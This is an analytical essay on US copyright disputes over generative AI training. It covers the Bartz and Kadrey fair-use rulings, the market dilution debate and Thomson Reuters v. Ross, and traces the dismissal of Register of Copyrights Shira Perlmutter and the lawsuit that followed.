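In July 2025 Newhoff developed the argument in *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, also on The Illusion of More. Copyright encourages people to create by giving them rights in what they make. Most AI output has no human author, so nobody gets those rights. Newhoff inferred that making it does not serve copyright's purpose. He applied this even to popular videos that combine a human script with AI footage, because many of their makers want a share of advertising revenue and don't need copyright.

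This inference is too broad. A list of Google Books search results is not a work of authorship either, yet the court found that the tool served copyright's purpose because of what people could learn from it. An uncopyrightable chatbot answer could serve that purpose in the same way.

Newhoff made an exception for AI systems that are "demonstrably" tools for creators. He accepted that a writer who used one to get from an idea to a story would further copyright's purpose. But other people can use the same product to fill Amazon and Spotify with "slop", and he doubted that a court could determine whether a product was on balance constructive or destructive.

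The exception affects whether Newhoff was consistent. In his post on *Google Books*, he objected to the claim that training is "inherently fair use", because courts must decide fair use case by case on the facts. Yet he generalised too. His filing would have denied the defence to a whole class of developers, and in July 2025 he concluded that in the context of copyright there were "far more reasons to disfavor fair use than to favor it". He could reconcile these positions with the case-by-case rule if courts asked whether each product mainly helps authors or replaces them. But if the facts are as hard to obtain as he thought, developers would lose almost every time, because they have the burden of proof.

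A more consistent position would be to treat the threat to authorship as a serious consideration under the fourth factor and require evidence of it in each case. A federal judge took roughly that approach in June 2025.

### Two rulings in one week

Two judges in the same federal court in northern California ruled that week on lawsuits by book authors. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) on 23 June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded millions of pirated books. It had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, and he ordered a trial over the piracy.

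Anthropic therefore won on training and lost on piracy. The case ended in one of the largest settlements in US copyright litigation, according to *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the Copyright Society's journal. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, gave the sum as $1.5 billion.

Alsup rejected the dilution theory. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an "explosion of competing works". In his view, this was not the kind of displacement that concerns the Copyright Act. The authors had challenged only the use of their books as training data, and American Action Forum's *The Future of AI Copyright Litigation* noted that Alsup left open whether he would have decided differently if the dispute had involved outputs.

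On 25 June Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, over the training of its Llama models. He agreed with Alsup that the use was highly transformative but accused him of brushing aside the harm to the market. He rejected Alsup's comparison to teaching children to write, because Meta's product could let one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought plaintiffs would often win cases like this one by arguing market dilution, but these plaintiffs had barely argued it and offered only speculation. According to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026), Chhabria stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful.

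Chhabria's theory matches the Office's, but he may not have taken it from the report. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) notes that he repeatedly asked during oral argument whether AI content could flood the market. His remarks about future cases were not necessary to his ruling for Meta and do not bind other judges.

Newhoff was delighted with the remarks, particularly as he did not think *Kadrey* was one of the stronger cases against AI developers. He thought Chhabria had recognised a danger to the incentive to create, which is a broader concern than dilution. He also saw a contradiction in the opinion, because if books and the AI output that competes with them both entertain and inform, they have the same purpose and the use should not count as transformative.

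This is a good objection to calling the use "highly" transformative. It is weaker against the Office's sliding scale, under which a model can serve several purposes and a developer gets less credit for those the original works also serve.

### The case against dilution

Critics of the Part 3 report argue that lawful competition from non-infringing works cannot count as harm under the fourth fair use factor. They can cite *Sega v. Accolade*, in which a games company had copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. The appeals court refused to treat the company's resulting sales of "works of the same type" as harm, and saw an increase in independently designed games as a benefit.

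The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had made a similar point in its comments to the Office, arguing that a use is more likely to be fair if it helps people create new works, and that users of a model can express their own messages. The EFF criticised the report in *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, which appeared on Techdirt. *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office’s Report on AI*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, described dilution as a "fringe theory" that too much creative work is bad.

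Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, runs ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits. Its commentary on the report, *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025), pointed out that no court had yet recognised the theory. It used the romance novels to show that the theory would let an author claim harm from a whole genre of AI books without showing that any of them infringed hers. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee that July, Lee (2025) called fair use in AI training a novel question of law that had caused sharp disagreement, by then even among federal judges.

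Brookings, a research institute in Washington, objected to using copyright to preserve a market for unwritten works "which may never exist". That objection applies directly to Newhoff's concern for future authorship. The Office's appeal to the word "effect" does not fully answer the critics, because some effects are not harms that copyright recognises. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a parody may destroy demand for the original without causing such harm.

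In July 2025 Newhoff called the industry's argument self-interested but conceded that it "has some merit under traditional fair use analysis", because courts can read the fourth factor as covering only the works in the lawsuit. He wanted them to read it more broadly because generative AI has no precedent. He was therefore asking judges to extend the law, which is harder than persuading them that existing law already favors the author.

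He later tried to avoid the objection by denying any competition. In *AI Works Do Not “Compete” with Works of Authorship*, on The Illusion of More, he argued that machine-made material is not a work of authorship, so copyright was never meant to encourage it as competition. Three law professors, Brian Frye, Jess Miers and Mateusz Blaszczyk, had written in a court brief that copyright is meant to promote similar but non-infringing works. Newhoff called their statement "legally correct but factually misleading". But a reader who buys an AI romance instead of a human one has switched products, whatever the law calls them. Most of the dilution claim depends on such switching, because without it the human author loses no sale.

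A better reply from supporters of dilution is that they are not asking courts to penalise competition in general, because a court reaches the fourth factor only if the developer has copied the author's book. The court then considers what would happen if that kind of copying became widespread. A novelist who has only read many romances hasn't copied them and so doesn't need a fair use defence.

That still leaves a problem of causation. Commenters told the Office about systems trained on licensed or public domain material, such as Adobe's image generator Firefly. If such a system would flood the market just as badly, the unlicensed copying does not cause the flood. Newhoff's broader argument has the same problem, because a fully licensed system, whose developer would not need fair use, might threaten authorship just as much.

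### Lost licence fees and the first appeal ruling

Authors in both California cases also claimed they had lost the fees developers should have paid to train on their books. Both judges refused to count this loss. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explained that Chhabria considered the claim circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee. If that counted as harm, the owner would win the fourth factor in every case.

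Newhoff quoted Keith Kupferschmid, the head of the Copyright Alliance, who replied that the circularity objection applies only to speculative markets and that a market in training licences already exists. The Office cited evidence of such a market in a report that Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, had earned $104 million in a year from AI licensing. But it doubted that markets would develop for some kinds of work, such as social media posts. It said that available licences weigh against fair use, while insurmountable barriers to licensing may weigh in favour.

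Newhoff also argued from *Tresona v. Burbank High School*, a case on a school's use of music that Chhabria had cited for the circularity objection. The court went on to say that owners cannot shut others out of parody, news reporting or other transformative uses by offering licences for them. Newhoff inferred that the objection depends on whether the use is transformative. That seems right, but it does not help the authors much, because both judges had found the training transformative. He therefore had to attack that finding too, which he called tautological.

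On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the copyright owner in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) called this the first federal appellate decision on AI training. Ross had trained a legal search engine on memos derived from headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, in Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best" and rejected fair use.

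The Copyright Alliance published an analysis of the ruling, Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills went further and summarised the ruling as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. That is probably too broad, because fair use depends on the facts of each case. But if the court relied on an emerging market, its reasoning supports Kupferschmid and Newhoff on licence fees. The reasoning helps them less on dilution, because Ross's system was not generative AI and competed directly with Westlaw.

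## The dismissal of Shira Perlmutter

The Librarian of Congress appoints the Register of Copyrights, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump tried to replace both officials. He dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May. The Copyright Office released its Part 3 report on AI training the next day. On 10 May the White House dismissed the Register, Shira Perlmutter, by email.

Trump named Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General and his former defence lawyer, as acting Librarian. Two other Justice Department officials were to join him: Paul Perkins as acting Register and Brian Nieves as acting deputy Librarian. When Perkins and Nieves came to the Library on 12 May, staff turned them away, according to a Wired story that Newhoff cited.

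### Newhoff's first reaction

Newhoff responded on 13 May in *The War on Smart Continues*, on The Illusion of More. He was even angrier than he had been with a16z. He called Trump a "mindless wrecking ball" set in motion by libertarian technologists, compared a White House adviser to Goebbels, and guessed that the next Librarian would be the singer Kid Rock. Among the insults he made four claims:

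- The Office rushed the report out because it expected Perlmutter to lose her job. Newhoff inferred this from the label, since the Office does not normally release "pre-publication" versions.
- The report was a "likely catalyst" for her dismissal.
- AI developers had lobbied the press and the administration to accept that training is always fair use, and that competition with China matters too much for copyright to interfere.
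- The two dismissals were an attack on the intent of the clause in the Constitution that allows copyright.

The claim about lobbying is plausible because a16z made much the same case to the Office in 2023, but lobbying for a legal position does not show that the company asked anyone to fire Perlmutter.

The constitutional claim is looser. Dismissing an adviser does not change any author's rights, and Newhoff supported the claim mostly with other events, such as cuts to arts funding and the takeover of the Kennedy Center. Two senior House Democrats, Joseph Morelle and Jamie Raskin, later made a narrower argument that does not depend on Trump's view of culture, in *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle* (2026), by Wydra, Gorod and colleagues. The Constitution gives Congress power over copyright, and Congress created the Register to advise it and put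 her under the Librarian. They argued that a president who removes her therefore interferes with Congress's own work.

Newhoff defended Hayden even though he had objected when she removed an earlier Register, Maria Pallante, in 2016. In *With Register Pallante Out, What Now?* he called that removal a "whiplash firing" that ought to worry Congress, and he defended Pallante as balanced and often willing to side against copyright owners. In a footnote to the 2025 post, he still described Pallante's removal as improper and expected to keep disagreeing with Hayden about copyright, but he considered this irrelevant to Hayden's own dismissal. The removals of Pallante and Perlmutter differ in law because Hayden held the office that appoints the Register, whereas in 2025 it was unclear whether Trump had any power over the Register.

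### Second thoughts in June

Newhoff next wrote about the matter in June, in *Questions But Not Chaos at the Copyright Office*, explaining that caution was more important than keeping up with every rumour. He now described accounts of the technology industry's role, and of the report's timing, as speculation. He granted that the report's release a day before the dismissal supported the theory that technology companies had tried to suppress or change the report. But he had also seen accounts that blamed Elon Musk, and others that set Musk's hostility to intellectual property against the interest of right-wing media companies in their own copyrights. He wrote that whichever narrative a reader favoured was "probably mostly wrong".

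By then Perlmutter had sued. As a layman, Newhoff found her case "compelling", but he would not predict the result because he did not know enough administrative law to anticipate the government's reply. He also disagreed with Digital Music News, which had reported "total chaos" at the Office, and he told creators not to panic yet. Staff were still processing registrations, although he assumed they had paused some advisory work, including a fourth report on AI.

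He expected Republicans in Congress to resist the White House too, though not to protect copyright. The Library includes the Congressional Research Service, which writes confidential reports for members of both parties, and none of them would want a president to control it.

Newhoff wrote that he stood by his "general views" of 13 May. He still thought that Trump had invited a constitutional conflict and that the Office should be non-partisan. But without quite admitting it, he had backed away from his earlier explanation of the dismissal. He had treated the report as a likely catalyst in May, but in June he presented that as one rumour among several.

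### Did the report cost Perlmutter her job?

The timing is the main evidence that the report prompted Perlmutter's dismissal. Morelle called it "no coincidence" in a press statement, which Politico reported and Currier (2025) reposted on an ethics blog. He alleged that Perlmutter had refused to approve Musk's plans to mine copyrighted works for AI training. In their court brief sixteen months later, Morelle and Raskin wrote more cautiously that the attempt to remove her was "seemingly in response" to the report.

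But if Newhoff was right that the Office rushed the report out, the timing suggests that he was wrong that the report triggered the dismissal, because the Office must have expected the dismissal before anyone could read the report. NISO's *Information Community Reacts to Firing of Register of Copyrights* (2025), from a standards body for libraries and publishers, quoted anonymous sources of Publishers Weekly who said the Office released the report because Perlmutter had heard that she was about to be dismissed. Moss (2025), writing in the Copyright Society's journal, also thought it more likely that the Office had rushed to publish than that the report had triggered the dismissal. Newhoff made both claims in the same post without addressing the tension between them. They are compatible if the White House already knew or guessed what the report would say, but he gave no evidence that it did.

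The Office said it released the report early in response to inquiries from Congress, as Lowenstein Sandler noted. This could be true even if the Office was also in a hurry. Members of Congress may have been asking for the report for some time, and the threat to Perlmutter may have determined the release date.

At the end of April, Tom Jones of the American Accountability Foundation, a right-wing group, told the Daily Mail that Trump should dismiss both Hayden and Perlmutter and bring an "America First agenda" to intellectual property. Newhoff quoted the remark to illustrate the hostility towards them. It is also further evidence against the idea that the report caused Perlmutter's dismissal, because at least one activist was publicly calling for both dismissals more than a week before the report came out.

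The choice of replacements also fits poorly with the theory that Trump cleared the Office on behalf of AI developers. PetaPixel's *Democrats and Republicans Unwilling to Hand Copyright Office to Big Tech* (2025) reported that Nieves had worked with the Republican congressman Jim Jordan on investigations of large technology companies. A lobbyist told The Verge that Blanche was "there to stick it to tech". One lobbyist's opinion is weak evidence, though, and the people in the administration who wanted Perlmutter out may not have been the ones who chose her successor. PetaPixel also reported that some politicians and industry experts believed the dismissals were meant to let DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Musk, into the Library.

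On this evidence, the report's publication probably did not prompt the dismissal, but the White House's expectations of what the Office would say about AI may have contributed to it.

### Who may dismiss a Register

Perlmutter's case starts from the Copyright Act, under which the Librarian appoints the Register. The Act does not specify who may remove the Register, and in such cases the power normally belongs to whoever makes the appointment. She accepts that presidents nominate Librarians, but argues that Trump could not install a temporary one. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets presidents temporarily fill vacancies in executive agencies, and she argues that the Library is not one. If she is right, Blanche was never acting Librarian, and neither her removal nor the appointment of Perkins had any effect.

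The government replies that the Register is an executive officer. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) complains of "improper judicial interference" with the president's power to remove such officers. In *Reply in Support of Application for Stay*, Sauer (2025) argues that both the Librarian and the Register belong to the executive branch for constitutional purposes.

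The Office's work gives this argument some force, because the Office makes rules that bind the public as well as advising Congress. In June 2026, for example, it began its regular review of exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026).

As a fallback, the government argues that if Blanche's appointment is invalid and the Library has no Librarian, the Constitution lets the president remove the Register himself. It also claims that he has inherent authority to appoint an acting Librarian, whatever the statutes provide.

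Morelle and Raskin answer with *Ex parte Hennen*, an 1839 case in which the Supreme Court held that a president who does not appoint an officer "has certainly no power to remove" that officer. They add that Trump can nominate a new Librarian, who could dismiss Perlmutter once confirmed by the Senate. This is a good reply to the argument from the vacancy, because Trump created the vacancy and has a lawful way to end it. It is a weaker argument that the Office belongs to Congress.

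### The lawsuit so far

Perlmutter filed her complaint on 22 May 2025. Six days later Judge Timothy Kelly, of the federal trial court in Washington, refused to issue a temporary order reinstating her. Newhoff, citing colleagues at the hearing, reported that Kelly had emphasized that any harm would fall on the Office, not Perlmutter, had found it significant that Congress had not intervened, and had called the Library a "unicorn" with both legislative and executive functions. Kelly refused her again that summer, and she appealed on 31 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perlmutter to Appeal Failed Bid To Regain Copyright Office Post* (2025).

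On 10 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to let Perlmutter return while the appeal continued. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Says Perlmutter Can Resume Register Role Pending Lawsuit Against Trump* (2025) quoted the majority's view that Kelly had overlooked "unusual actions relating to the discharge itself", which distinguished her case from other removals. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the majority also thought she would probably succeed in showing that her dismissal was unlawful under the Copyright Act and the law on vacancies.

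Judge Justin Walker dissented. Bloomberg Law's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal* quoted his view that the Library's regulation of copyright is "squarely a component of the executive branch". He thought that even if a dismissal was unlawful, a court order could do more lasting harm to the government than losing the post would do to the officer.

The appeals court refused to reconsider, and in October the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. On 26 November the justices put off a decision until they had considered two other disputes over presidential dismissals. Justice Clarence Thomas would have sided with the government at once (Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now* (2025)). The Court denied the request on 30 June 2026, but did not rule on the merits (Mount's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter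 for Now* (2026)).

Both sides now argue over what the two other cases mean for Perlmutter. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress can create officers to "assist it with its functions", which Morelle and Raskin quote in her support. The trial court asked for written arguments on that decision by 14 August. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court temporarily protected Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook from removal. *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Perlmutter relied on that decision at the end of August when she urged the appeals court to overturn Kelly's refusal. The government has told the same court that *Cook* does not entitle her to stay in office (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The appeal was still undecided in autumn 2026.

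### The Office after her return

Perlmutter therefore still runs the Copyright Office, and she appeared before a Senate subcommittee as Register on 12 May 2026. In *Year in Review* (2025) she wrote that the Office had kept up its policy work and service to the public despite a long government shutdown. Her account is hardly neutral, but it supports Newhoff's advice not to panic.

The Part 3 report is still available, but the Office has not issued a final version. In 2025, Moss warned that the Office might rescind the report before his readers saw his article. Perlmutter still called it a pre-publication version in December 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler was still waiting for the final one in July 2026. Perlmutter had been back for nearly ten months by then, so her dismissal cannot explain the whole delay. The firm expected formal publication to give copyright owners more persuasive authority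 in court and to cause friction with Trump's policy of faster AI development. Publication may make little practical difference, since judges can already read the text and the Office has promised no substantive changes.

Newhoff soon returned to other subjects, including fair use and the film studios' lawsuit against Midjourney. As of June 2026, he had added nothing about the dismissal to The Illusion of More's collection of posts on the Library of Congress.

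Congress may change the rules before the courts finish interpreting them. On 8 June 2026 the House passed a bill under which the president would choose the Register, subject to Senate confirmation, and congressional leaders would choose the Librarian. Bloomberg Law's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) treated the bill as a transfer of power to the president. Morelle, who supported it, said the Office would remain in the legislative branch. The bill fits Newhoff's guess about what Congress would defend, because Congress would secure the Library and its research service but give up the choice of Register.

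In 2017 the House passed a bill to make the Register of Copyrights a presidential appointee, and Newhoff dismissed its opponents as "the usual suspects in anti-copyright circles". This suggests that in 2025 he objected to Trump acting without Congress, not to presidents choosing Registers.
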